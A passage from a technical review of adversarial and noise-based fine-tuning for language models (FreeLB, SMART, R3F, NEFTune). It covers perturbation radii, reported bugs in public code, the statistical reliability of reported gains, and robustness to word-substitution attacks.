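Gu and colleagues suggest that adversarial pre-training is most useful when the pre-training text is varied and unlike the text of the later task. The table fits this explanation, since the penalty helped the model pre-trained only on Wikipedia and did almost nothing for the one pre-trained on PubMed. But the difference could have other causes. The PubMed model started from higher scores, which left less room for improvement, and the Wikipedia comparison on these datasets did not include the longer-trained BERT. On SQuAD and MNLI, longer training alone had accounted for a quarter to a half of the apparent gain.

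## Setting the size and shape of the perturbation

FreeLB, SMART and ALUM all search for a perturbation within a fixed radius, but they measure that radius differently. FreeLB limits the norm of the perturbation over the whole text, while SMART limits the change to each number in the embeddings. A published radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used, how long the text was and how large the embeddings were.

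### What each norm limits

Suppose a text has *m* word pieces with *d* numbers each, and δᵢ is the part of the perturbation that falls on word *i*. A whole-text bound limits the norm of all *md* numbers together, a per-word bound limits the length of each δᵢ, and a per-coordinate bound limits the largest single entry. These quantities are related by

$$\|\delta\|_F\;\le\;\sqrt{m}\,\max_i\|\delta_i\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{md}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

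The choice between a whole-text and a per-word radius also changes how the perturbation is distributed among the words. In "The film was dull", suppose the gradient of the loss has length 0.9 at "dull", 0.3 at "film" and 0.1 at each of the other two words. With a whole-text radius of 0.2, the worst perturbation moves each word in proportion to its gradient, so "dull" moves by 0.19, "film" by 0.06 and the others by 0.02 each. With a per-word radius of 0.1, every word moves by 0.1, and the total norm is again 0.2. To a first approximation, the loss rises by 0.19 with the whole-text radius and 0.14 with the per-word radius.

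A whole-text bound gives the search more freedom to concentrate the perturbation on the words that most affect the loss, but it also allows one word to move a long way. A per-coordinate bound spreads the perturbation most evenly, because its worst case moves every coordinate by the full radius, however little that coordinate affects the loss.

### Converting the published radii

Jiang et al. and Liu et al. both state a per-coordinate radius of 0.00001. A text of 128 word pieces with 768 numbers each has 98,304 coordinates, so the L2 norm of the whole perturbation is at most 0.00001 × √98,304, or about 0.0031.

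In the released weights of the smaller BERT, the embedding of a word piece typically has a norm of about 1.4. A text of 128 word pieces therefore has a norm of about 1.4 × √128, or 16, and the largest allowed perturbation is 0.02% of that. Even if the embeddings had a tenth of this norm, the perturbation would be only 0.2% of the text's norm.

Miyato and colleagues used far larger perturbations. They normalised their embeddings so that each coordinate has a variance of 1 across the training text, which gives a typical 256-dimensional embedding a norm of 16. An average IMDB review has 239 words, so its embeddings together have a norm of about 16 × √239, or 247. They tuned the radius separately for each method, but found that 5, about 2% of that norm, worked very well for both adversarial losses.

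Zhu and colleagues set the radius at 1% of each text's norm when they checked whether searches from different starting points reached the same loss. For the 128-piece text, that would be a total norm of 0.16, about 50 times the limit that Jiang and colleagues state. A single FreeLB ascent step on RTE has a length of 0.03, ten times that limit.

A radius defined as a percentage also adjusts for text length, whereas a fixed whole-text radius is proportionally smaller for long texts. With the IMDB embeddings, a radius of 5 is about 7% of the norm for a 20-word text but 1.1% for the longest reviews, in which Miyato and colleagues perturbed up to 400 words from each end.

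The stated radius may also have little effect on the search. Suppose FreeLB uses a radius of 0.2, a step size of 0.03 and three passes. The random start typically has length 0.115, and the last point used for training is two steps away, which adds an adversarial part of length 0.06. Because the start is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, the total length is about 0.13, well inside the bound. Doubling the radius would lengthen the random part but leave the adversarial part at 0.06. Enlarging the adversarial part would require a larger step size or more steps.

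### SMART's radius in the public code

The public code casts doubt on whether the radius of 0.00001 ever limited anything. The clearest example is Schneider's *smart pytorch* (2022), an independent reimplementation of SMART. Its documentation describes a parameter called epsilon as the "noise norm constraint", with a default of 0.000001. In the code, however, epsilon appears only in a divisor:

$$\delta_i=\frac{s_i}{\|s_i\|_\infty+\epsilon},\qquad s_i=r_i+\eta\,g_i$$

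Here rᵢ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001, gᵢ is the gradient of the gap between predictions, and η is a step size of 0.001. Dividing a vector by its largest entry makes that entry 1, and epsilon only prevents division by zero. No later step scales the result down to the intended radius.

The largest of 768 such noise values is usually about 0.000033, so even if the gradient adds nothing, the largest entry of each word's perturbation is about 0.97, nearly 100,000 times the published limit. Raising epsilon to 0.00001 would lower that entry to about 0.77, so a larger "radius" gives a smaller perturbation.

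A typical entry would be about 0.29, which gives each word's perturbation a norm of about 8, nearly six times that of a BERT word embedding. The package's RoBERTa example instead perturbs the output of the whole embedding layer, after layer normalisation has rescaled each word's vector to a standard size. Before any learned rescaling, such a vector has a norm of about 28, so the perturbation would still be 29% as large.

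The perturbation's direction is also almost entirely random. Near the clean text, the gradient of the divergence is approximately Hr, where H is the Hessian from virtual adversarial training and r is the random noise. Power iteration would use Hr alone, but this code uses r + 0.001Hr. In the earlier toy classifier, the largest eigenvalue of H is 2.6, so the update lengthens the adversarial part of the noise by only 0.26%. The published algorithm avoids this by dividing the gradient by its largest entry before taking the step, which makes the step far longer than the noise.

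Jiang, Liu and their co-authors released their code in *mt-dnn*, a repository that offers SMART as a training option. Users have reported that this code follows the same order of operations, multiplying the gradient by the step size, adding the noise, and then dividing the sum by its largest entry. One user found that the gradient term was around 10⁻¹³, compared with noise of around 10⁻⁵. If so, the supposedly adversarial perturbation is just the initial noise made about 30,000 times larger.

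Another user pointed out that the code adds position vectors and applies layer normalisation twice, because it passes embeddings that already include both to a function that expects plain word embeddings. The radius therefore applies to vectors that differ from the model's usual input.

Given these reports, it is unsafe to assume that a perturbation size of 0.00001 produced SMART's scores. The reports do not establish which size did, since the published experiments may have used another version of the code. They also do not establish ALUM's radius, since ALUM's code was released separately.

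A rough calculation also suggests that a bound of 0.00001 would have been too tight to have much effect. For small perturbations, SMART's symmetrised penalty is at most the largest eigenvalue of H times the squared norm of the perturbation. With a norm of 0.0031, the penalty could reach 0.05 only if the eigenvalue were about 5,000. If a two-label model gives each label a probability of 0.5, an eigenvalue that large means that moving the embeddings by 0.01, less than a thousandth of the text's norm, could change the logit by 1.4. A pre-trained encoder is unlikely to be that sensitive on typical examples. If dropout draws a new mask on each pass, the masks would probably make the predictions differ more than the perturbation would.

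Anyone reusing the code can correct the size by multiplying the normalised perturbation by the intended radius, and the direction by normalising the gradient before adding the noise. They can detect a wrong size within a few updates by printing the norm of the final perturbation next to that of the embeddings. To check the direction, they can compute the cosine similarity between each word's final perturbation and its initial noise, which stays close to 1 if the gradient has contributed almost nothing.

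### How a model can outgrow the radius

A perturbation of fixed radius has less effect if the embeddings grow during training. The toy classifier had to shrink its weights to keep its predictions unchanged when its embeddings grew. BERT does not need to do this when the perturbation applies to plain word embeddings, as in FreeLB, because BERT adds the word, position and segment vectors and then applies layer normalisation. If training doubled all three vectors, the normalised sum would stay the same, and so would every prediction on clean text, but a perturbation of fixed length would have only half its former effect.

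This probably matters little in a short fine-tuning run. Adam, the usual optimiser, changes each number by at most roughly the learning rate per update. At a learning rate of 0.00002, the 470 updates of a typical run on RTE could move a number by about 0.009, while a typical entry in a BERT embedding is about 0.05. A run on MNLI has around 74,000 updates, and pre-training has many more, so the embeddings could grow substantially in both.

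The normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used stops the model from making the perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings. But it does not give every word the same norm, so a perturbation of the same size can still be relatively large for one word and small for another.

He, Liu and colleagues (2020) observed in *DeBERTa*, which introduced a successor to BERT, that the norms of embeddings vary between words and between models, and that this variation grows in models with billions of parameters, making adversarial training unstable. Their solution, scale-invariant fine-tuning (SiFT), normalises the word embeddings before perturbing them. According to *SiFT for Improved Generalization*, the perturbation comes after layer normalisation, and the method otherwise follows SMART.

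Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a word vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Every 768-number vector then has a norm of about 28, so the model cannot make a fixed-size perturbation relatively smaller by enlarging the original embedding. With a learned multiplier after the normalisation, the model could do this by increasing the multiplier and shrinking the next layer's weights.

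Pengcheng He and colleagues reported that SiFT substantially improved fine-tuned models and helped larger ones more, but they used it only for their 1.5-billion-parameter model on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and left a fuller study for later. That model scored 89.9, just above the human baseline of 89.8 and T5's 89.3. The score also reflects DeBERTa's new architecture and pre-training, so it does not isolate SiFT's contribution.

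### A separate budget for each word

Li and Qiu (2020), in *Token-Aware Virtual Adversarial Training*, argued that a bound on the whole text controls the perturbation too coarsely. They introduced a limit for each word piece. They also kept a table that stores an accumulated perturbation for every piece in the vocabulary, so that the search can start from earlier results for the same piece instead of random noise.

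The table is meant to give short searches a better starting point. A word such as "dull" may occur in hundreds of training examples, and ordinary methods discard the perturbation after each one. A stored perturbation helps if the harmful direction for "dull" is similar from one sentence to the next, but it should help much less if the direction depends mostly on context.

Li and Qiu reported that their method raised the smaller BERT's GLUE score from 78.3 to 80.9, while FreeLB had raised the same published baseline to 79.4. The result is encouraging, but the method changed both the shape of the bound and the starting point of the perturbation, so the gain can't be attributed to per-word bounds alone. Giving every word the same bound also has an obvious drawback, because it allows as large a perturbation to "the" as to "dull".

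### Directions towards real words

Sato and colleagues restricted the direction of the perturbation instead of dividing up its length. For each word in a text, they find the ten nearest words in the embedding space and draw a vector of length 1 towards each. The perturbation of that word is a weighted sum of these vectors:

$$\delta_i=\sum_{k=1}^{10}a_{ik}\,u_{ik},\qquad \|a\|_2\le\epsilon$$

Here u_ik is the vector from word *i* towards its *k*-th neighbour, a_ik is its weight, and *a* is the list of all the weights in the text. The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and scales it to length ε. A neighbour gets a large weight if moving the word towards it would raise the loss quickly. The algorithm considers only ten neighbours per word because comparing every word with the whole vocabulary would take too much computation.

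In the toy classifier, suppose the word at (0.4, 0.2) has one neighbour directly above it and one directly to its left. The vectors towards them are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the gradient of the loss is (−0.36, −0.48). With ε = 0.2, the weights on the two vectors are −0.16 and 0.12. The negative weight means the perturbation moves away from the first neighbour. The total perturbation is (−0.12, −0.16), the same as without the restriction, because two perpendicular directions cover the whole plane. In a space of 256 dimensions, ten directions cover only a small part, so the restriction is severe.

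Sato and colleagues expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but the restricted version did slightly better in most of their tests. The table shows error rates in percent.

| Dataset | Adversarial | Adversarial, restricted | Virtual adversarial | Virtual adversarial, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.12 | 6.08 | 5.69 | 5.66 |
| Elec | 5.94 | 5.58 | 5.66 | 5.18 |
| RCV1 | 10.93 | 10.07 | 11.80 | 11.68 |
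| Rotten Tomatoes | 15.84 | 14.24 | 14.26 | 14.12 |
| DBpedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

On DBpedia, the restricted adversarial loss did worse than the baseline, which had an error of 0.94%. On grammatical error detection, the restricted and unrestricted scores were almost identical.

Sato and colleagues concluded that the directions of real words carry useful information. Some of their method's gain may instead come from a different size of perturbation, because they used a radius of 5 for the unrestricted methods and 15 for their own. The radius of 15 limits the weights on the directions, not the perturbation itself. If each word's ten directions all pointed the same way, its perturbation could be √10 times as long as its vector of weights, and the total norm could reach 47. If the directions partly cancelled, the perturbation would be shorter than 15.

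Simpler ways of moving towards real words did not work as well. On labelled IMDB reviews, moving each word towards a random one of its ten neighbours gave an error of 6.69%, using only the best direction gave 6.64%, and random noise gave 6.74%. The benefit seems to depend on combining several directions with suitable weights.

The restriction also makes the perturbations easier to interpret, which was its main purpose. In one positive review, the strongest direction for "better" pointed towards "worse". Without the restriction, the closest match for a perturbation was often meaningless, such as a misspelling of "unfortunately" in place of "practise". Sato and colleagues also turned some perturbations into real adversarial texts. For example, changing "this" to "that" in one negative review made the classifier label it positive.

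The size of the perturbation still matters when every direction leads to a real word. A review in which "worse" replaces "better" may need the opposite label, so training on the full replacement under the original label would teach the model a mistake. The perturbation therefore has to stop well short of the neighbouring word.

### Signs of a poorly chosen radius

The distance between words gives a rough upper limit. In the IMDB baseline of Miyato and colleagues, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" was 0.361. If both embeddings have the typical norm of 16, they are about 13.6 apart, and the midpoint is 6.8 from each. A radius of 5 could not carry "good" to the midpoint even if the perturbation put its entire length on that word. (Defence against word substitution may call for a larger radius, because a real replacement covers the whole distance.)

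Below that limit, researchers have to tune the radius on held-out data. A radius is probably too small if:

- the loss on perturbed text is almost the same as on clean text;
- the perturbation changes predictions less than a new dropout mask does;
- doubling the radius has no effect on held-out scores beyond the usual variation between runs.

Signs that it is too large include:

- The loss on clean text stays high, or the model becomes much less confident, as happened with standard ascent on CoLA.
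- A model trained with a virtual adversarial loss gives nearly the same probabilities for every text.
- Many perturbed embeddings lie closer to a different word than to their own.
- More runs fail to converge than with ordinary fine-tuning.

The ratio of the perturbation's norm to the text's norm is worth checking throughout training. If it falls steadily while the radius stays fixed, the embeddings are growing, and a radius that was suitable at the start may be too small by the end.

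## Checking that the adversarial direction earns its cost

Searching for a harmful direction makes fine-tuning take two to three times as much computation. The search is worthwhile only if random noise, which needs no search, works less well. Some experiments found that noise raised accuracy about as much as an adversarial perturbation, even though simple geometry suggests that noise should have almost no effect. Many of the reported differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

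### What the geometry predicts

In *n* dimensions, the absolute cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages about √(2/(π*n*)). An average IMDB review is represented by 61,184 numbers, so the absolute cosine between random noise and the gradient averages only about 0.003. To a first approximation, noise changes the loss by 0.3% as much as an adversarial perturbation of the same length, and it lowers the loss half the time. To match an adversarial perturbation of length 5, the noise would need a length of about 1,550, six times the norm of the review itself.

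The gap is even larger for the virtual adversarial loss. For perturbations of length ε, the average and the largest divergence are approximately

$$\text{average}\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{n},\qquad \text{largest}\approx\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

Here tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues and λ₁ is the largest of them. With two labels, tr(H) equals λ₁, so the average divergence is 1/61,184 of the largest.

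But in the IMDB control described earlier, random noise produced about two-fifths of the improvement. Either these approximations are inaccurate at the radius used, or part of the improvement does not depend on how much the perturbation raises the loss.

### Replacing the search with noise

Aghajanyan and colleagues kept SMART's penalty on changed predictions but replaced the search with random noise. Their method, R3F, minimises

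$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f(X)\,\big\|\,f(X+z)\big)$$

where L is the ordinary loss, KL_S is the two-way divergence from SMART and λ is the weight of the penalty. The entries of the noise z come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.00001, or from a uniform distribution between −0.00001 and 0.00001. A variant called R4F also rescales the classification layer so that it cannot magnify changes in the encoder's output.

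Aghajanyan and colleagues estimate that an update takes as much computation as three forward passes for ordinary fine-tuning, four for R3F and six for SMART with one ascent step. They count R3F's backward pass once, although it has to cover both the clean and the noisy text. Counting each text separately gives six for R3F and nine for SMART. Either way, R3F takes a third less computation than SMART.

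The table shows median scores for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets. "Improved" fine-tuning trains for longer and adds a correction to the optimiser, explained below. The FreeLB scores come from Zhu and colleagues, who used five runs, and the others come from Aghajanyan and colleagues, who used ten.

| Task | Ordinary | Improved | FreeLB | R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
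| RTE | 86.6 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 84.4 | 89.1 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| CoLA | 66.2 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| Film-review sentiment | 96.4 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.2 |

R3F scores higher than FreeLB on two tasks and lower on three, and no gap is larger than 0.6 points. On this evidence, the two methods are about equally accurate.

Improved fine-tuning had a higher median score on film reviews (96.9) than R3F (96.2) or R4F (96.8), although Aghajanyan and colleagues also wrote that both methods beat ordinary and improved fine-tuning throughout. On the other four tasks, improved fine-tuning alone achieved between two-fifths and two-thirds of R3F's gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary score on MRPC looks especially weak, because Zhu and colleagues reached a median of 90.7 with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

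The comparison with SMART is similar. R3F's best runs matched SMART's published scores on MNLI (91.1) and QQP (92.4) and were slightly better on CoLA (71.2 against 70.6). SMART did better on RTE (92.0 against 88.5), but that advantage disappeared on the test set.

These results are strong evidence that a search isn't needed, but they may be weak evidence about the effect of noise. With two labels, the average penalty from the noise is about σ²λ₁, where σ, the noise's standard deviation, is 0.00001. For the penalty to reach even 0.01, λ₁ would have to be 100 million, far above the 5,000 that seemed unlikely in the calculation for SMART's stated radius.

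Dropout is a better explanation, as it may be for SMART. If each forward pass draws a new dropout mask, R3F mainly trains the model to make similar predictions under different masks. Running R3F with σ set to zero would test this.

Users of SMART's public code reported that its perturbations were almost entirely random, so a tie with SMART may only show that two kinds of noise perform equally well. FreeLB is a better test because it normalises the gradient before each step.

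*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) leaves FreeLB and SMART out of its baselines on the grounds that R3F had outperformed both. The medians do not justify that conclusion, but R3F requires less computation, so it is a sensible method to try first.

*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* compares noise and adversarial perturbations more directly, using the smaller BERT and the same training objective for both. On MNLI, ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.3, noise 84.1 and adversarial training 85.2. On DREAM, a test of dialogue comprehension, the scores were 63.0, 63.6 and 64.0, in the same order. On AlphaNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible explanation of a story, noise and adversarial training both scored 64.9, slightly below the 65.2 of ordinary fine-tuning.

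The direction therefore seems to matter on MNLI, where the test set is large. But both methods used the same bound on the perturbation, and the geometry implies that noise is at a great disadvantage when it has the same length as the adversarial perturbation. A fairer test would tune the length of the noise separately.

### Judging a one-point gain

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 625 times on each of three small tasks, changing only the random seeds that set the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. The standard deviation of the scores was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC and 10.1 on CoLA, partly because some runs did no better than always choosing the most common label. On film-review sentiment, which has far more training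 data, it was 0.3 points.

The best run from a search over random seeds scored 77.3 on RTE, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model. Such a search can therefore produce a larger gain than almost any adversarial method. Fixing one seed does not solve the problem. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that on RTE, the initial weights contribute about as much variation as data order and dropout combined.

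A fair comparison must use the same statistic for both methods. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. RoBERTa's standard deviation on RTE is around 1.5 points, so comparing one method's best of ten with another's typical run would show a gain of about 2.3 points even if the methods were equally good. In their main table, Aghajanyan and colleagues compare R3F's best of ten runs with FreeLB's median of five.

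Tuning can also make a method look better than it is. Aghajanyan and colleagues listed four penalty weights and two types of noise for R3F on GLUE, giving eight combinations. If all eight worked equally well, the best would still score about 1.4 standard deviations above average by chance. They gave the methods they ran equal tuning budgets, which makes those comparisons fairer, but they used published scores for FreeLB.

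More runs reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. If *s* is the standard deviation across runs and Δ is the true difference between the methods, each method needs about 16(*s*/Δ)² runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a one-point gain takes about 35 runs per method, whereas most papers in this field used five or ten.

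Extra runs also don't make the development set any larger. Dodge and colleagues counted 277 examples in RTE's development set, so each example accounts for 0.36 points and a one-point gain is about three examples. Suppose two models disagree on 21 examples, and the new one is right on 12 of them and the old one on 9. Tossing a fair coin 21 times would give a split at least this uneven about two times in three.

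MNLI's main development set has about 9,800 examples, so a one-point gain means about 98 more correct answers. If the models disagreed at the same rate as in the RTE example, their disagreements would split about 421 to 323. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 trials.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that, on the test sets for several GLUE tasks, most attempted comparisons with the best existing models would have too little statistical power to reliably detect a real difference. Low power also makes exaggerated results more likely, because only an unusually large measured difference will look significant.

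The baseline should also get the same amount of computation. Three-step FreeLB takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, and the best of three ordinary runs scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With Zhu and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.7 points for ordinary fine-tuning on RTE, picking the best of three adds 1.4 points on the development set, more than half of FreeLB's 2.5-point gain. Some of those 1.4 points would disappear on new data, because they come partly from choosing a lucky run.

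Failed runs can make a baseline look worse than it needs to be. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced failures of large models to vanishing gradients, which leave the lower layers almost unchanged. Researchers had usually blamed small datasets. To test that explanation, Mosbach and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples from each of three tasks, with 25 seeds. Many runs failed after three passes through the reduced data, but training for as many updates as on the full dataset almost eliminated the failures.

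They recommended training for longer and using bias correction, a standard part of the Adam optimiser that BERT's original fine-tuning recipe had left out. At update *t*, it multiplies the learning rate by

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t}$$

Adam's bias correction multiplies the step size by about 0.15 at the tenth update and 0.31 at the hundredth, so without it the early steps are several times too large. An adversarial method that only prevents failed runs has little value if this correction also prevents them without extra computation. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in the smaller BERT, so results on that model are easier to interpret.

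By these standards, the best-supported gain is on MNLI with the smaller BERT. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, and Jiang and colleagues, who introduced SMART, each reported an improvement of 1.1 points. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports reruns in which FreeLB raised the score from 84.3 to 85.5 and SMART raised it to 85.6. Both also raised the F1 score on QQP, from 71.6 to 73.1 with FreeLB and to 72.7 with SMART.

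The same reruns showed no overall benefit on five other tasks, which covered named entities, dialogue, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. The average score was 56.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 56.2 with SMART. The paper reports an average of 56.4 for FreeLB, but the five individual scores average 56.0. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, the score fell from 65.3 with ordinary fine-tuning to 62.8 with FreeLB and 63.3 with SMART.

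*BERTer*, a small independent project, is much weaker evidence. Two Stanford students trained one model on three tasks at once and added SMART's adversarial penalty. Accuracy on paraphrase detection rose from 0.369 to 0.485, but sentiment accuracy fell from 0.314 to 0.253 and the correlation for sentence similarity fell from 0.199 to 0.123.

Even the improvement on paraphrase detection is doubtful. An accuracy of 0.369 is roughly what a model would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. Calling no pair a paraphrase would give about 0.63, which is still better than the model with SMART did. The students did not report repeated runs. The same base model reached a sentiment accuracy of 0.519 when fine-tuned on that task alone. The baseline had evidently not learned the tasks properly, so the experiment is weak evidence about SMART.

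### Why accuracy might improve

Researchers have offered several explanations for the gains. One is that local smoothness, or making similar predictions for nearby embeddings, reduces overfitting. Zhu and colleagues' robustness measurements fit this explanation on RTE but not on MRPC.

Resisting strong attacks also does not reliably improve accuracy. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* reports that adversarial perturbations raised the training loss more than noise did on all four tasks it tested. Training on them improved accuracy on MNLI and film reviews but reduced it by 3.4 points on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Smoothness may contribute to the gains, but it cannot be enough by itself.

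Liu and colleagues suggested that perturbed embeddings stay closer to real data than perturbed pixels do. Experiments by Sato and colleagues give this some support, since restricting perturbations to the directions of real words lowered the error in eight of ten comparisons. But a random direction is very unlikely to lead towards another realistic text, so if random noise helps as much as adversarial perturbations, realism cannot be the main cause of the improvement.

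FreeLB's gains may also come from its larger effective batch of perturbed copies. This cannot explain SMART's gains, because SMART does not average the label loss over several perturbed copies. Zhu and colleagues' dropout experiment is also evidence against this explanation. Drawing a new dropout mask on each pass makes the copies more varied, so it should help if variety is the source of the benefit. Instead, it lowered FreeLB's scores. But the new masks also make the search less accurate, which could have lowered the scores, so the experiment does not rule out the explanation.

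*Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* used cosine similarity to compare the encoder's output vectors, which represent each word in its context, before and after a perturbation. On MNLI and film reviews, where adversarial training helped, the vectors changed substantially. On DREAM and HellaSwag, they changed about as little as they did under random noise, even though the perturbations raised the loss. The paper concludes that such attacks mainly fool the small classifier on top of the encoder, so training on them does little to improve the encoder.

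To test this, its authors added a term to the attack that rewards it for changing the encoder's output:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_F\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(X+\delta),y\big)-\tau\,\cos\big(h(X),\,h(X+\delta)\big)$$

Here h is the encoder's output and τ is the weight of the new term. The resulting method, CreAT, raised the average on the five tasks from 56.3 to 58.3. On RACE, where the other methods had lowered the score, it scored 68.0, compared with 65.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

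In one ablation, the attack was designed only to change the encoder's output. Scores on DREAM and AlphaNLI still improved, but the MNLI score fell to 83.5, below ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the encoder's output is therefore not enough to explain the gains on MNLI, where they are most reliable.

Two other findings are also compatible with an improved encoder. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze the encoder and trained a new linear layer for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results on all six, and either R3F or R4F gave the best. They argued that ordinary fine-tuning destroys general-purpose features, which they call representational collapse, and that their penalty limits the damage. Altinisik and colleagues analysed individual neurons and attributed the better generalisation from perturbed embeddings to "more specialized"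 neurons. The first finding does not require an adversarial direction, because R3F does not use one.

### Random noise in instruction tuning

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, applied noise to instruction tuning, which trains a text-generating model on pairs of instructions and responses. Their method adds noise to the embeddings of each training text and minimises the ordinary loss. It has no adversarial search and no penalty on changed predictions, so it takes essentially no extra computation. The noise is

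$$z=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u,\qquad u_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-1,1)$$

where L is the number of word pieces, d is the number of values in each embedding and α sets the scale. The total length of the noise is about α/√3, whatever the length of the text. With α = 5, it is about 2.9, so each piece moves by about 0.41 in a text of 50 pieces but only 0.13 in one of 512. Jain and colleagues borrowed this rule from FreeLB, which uses it for the random starting point. With only one pass per minibatch, FreeLB would train on that starting point alone and be the same as NEFTune.

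They mainly tested LLaMA-2, a family of openly available models from Meta, on AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, a model responds to 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

| Training data | Ordinary | NEFTune |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8% | 64.7% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3% | 79.6% |
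| ShareGPT | 68.7% | 76.3% |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0% | 70.6% |

The 70-billion-parameter version improved from 75.0% to 88.8% on Evol-Instruct. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness hardly changed. The gains were smaller with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on Alpaca improved its win rate, as judged by ChatGPT, from 26.7% to at most 31.4%.

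These gains are far larger than the usual one or two points on GLUE, but NEFTune also made answers much longer. After training on Alpaca, the average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of length with LLaMA-1, which had a win rate of 32.4% after ordinary training and 62.0% with NEFTune. Prompting the ordinary model for a long and comprehensive answer raised its rate to 48.0%, more than half of the improvement, although its answers averaged only 621 characters. Forcing it to write about as much as the NEFTune model gave 38.6%, but that control prevents the model from stopping when it has finished, so the extra text may be poor.

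Length therefore explains a good part of the gain but probably not all of it. In a small human study, the paper's own authors compared answers to 140 instructions in random order, preferring NEFTune in 88 cases and ordinary training in 30, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, NEFTune won 74.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% in the same kind of direct comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. The human result still favours NEFTune, but it suggests that GPT-4's ratings exaggerate the difference.

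Jain and colleagues suggest that noise reduces overfitting to the exact wording, format and length of the training responses. After training on Alpaca, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on that dataset than the model trained without noise, but a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, and it reproduced the training responses less closely. They also checked whether the noise changed any words. In 5,200 Alpaca examples, every perturbed embedding stayed closest to its original word piece at all noise levels used in the main experiments. They acknowledge that they can't conclusively explain why the method works.

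The paper also compares random noise directly with FreeLB, using ChatGPT to judge the outputs of LLaMA-1 models trained on Evol-Instruct. The win rate was 62.3% with ordinary training, 63.5% with FreeLB after tuning and 67.5% with random noise. With 805 instructions, each rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so FreeLB's gain could easily be chance. Random noise, which is also the starting point for FreeLB's adversarial search, did better than FreeLB by a more suggestive margin, but this result comes from one model and one dataset.

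## Testing against word-substitution attacks

Researchers use the word "robustness" for three different properties, and a model can have one of them without the others:

- **Embedding robustness**, which Zhu and colleagues measured for FreeLB, is stability under small perturbations of the embeddings.
- **Accuracy on hard examples** is the share of correct answers on a fixed test set that people or programs designed to defeat earlier models.
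- **Resistance to an adaptive attack** is the share of texts a model still classifies correctly when the attacker can query that model and choose each change according to its answers.

Someone trying to get a message past a spam filter would use an adaptive attack. The SMART and ALUM papers base their claims of robustness mainly on accuracy on hard examples.

### The "strictly stronger" attacker

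Zhu and colleagues described an attacker who can alter embeddings as strictly stronger than one who can only edit text. If so, a model that withstands every change to its embeddings must also withstand every word substitution.

The argument fails once the embedding attacker has to stay within a radius, because a replacement word may lie outside it. Suppose the toy classifier embeds "good" at (0.4, 0.2) and the near-synonym "decent" at (0.1, −0.2), which is 0.5 away. Within a radius of 0.2 around "good", the worst perturbation lowers the logit from 2.0 to 1.0, so the prediction stays "positive". But replacing "good" with "decent" lowers the logit to −0.5, which changes the prediction to "negative".

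A radius of 0.5 would include "decent", but it could also include words with a different meaning. If "bad" is at (0.2, −0.2), it is 0.45 from "good", so training at this radius would teach the classifier that "bad" is positive.

In real models too, the perturbations used in adversarial training are much smaller than the change made by substituting a word. In the LSTM baseline of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, the embeddings of "good" and "bad" had a cosine distance of 0.361. A typical BERT word embedding has a norm of about 1.4, so two BERT embeddings with that cosine distance would be about 1.2 apart. Altinisik and colleagues trained with a radius of 0.003, about 400 times smaller. An attacker can also replace many words at once.

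Training within a small radius can still help, because it may push the decision boundary well beyond that radius. In the toy example, the boundary is 0.4 from "good". If training moved it to 0.6 in every direction, "decent" would be classified correctly even though no training perturbation had reached it. Only a test with real substitutions can show whether this happens.

### Hard examples written in advance

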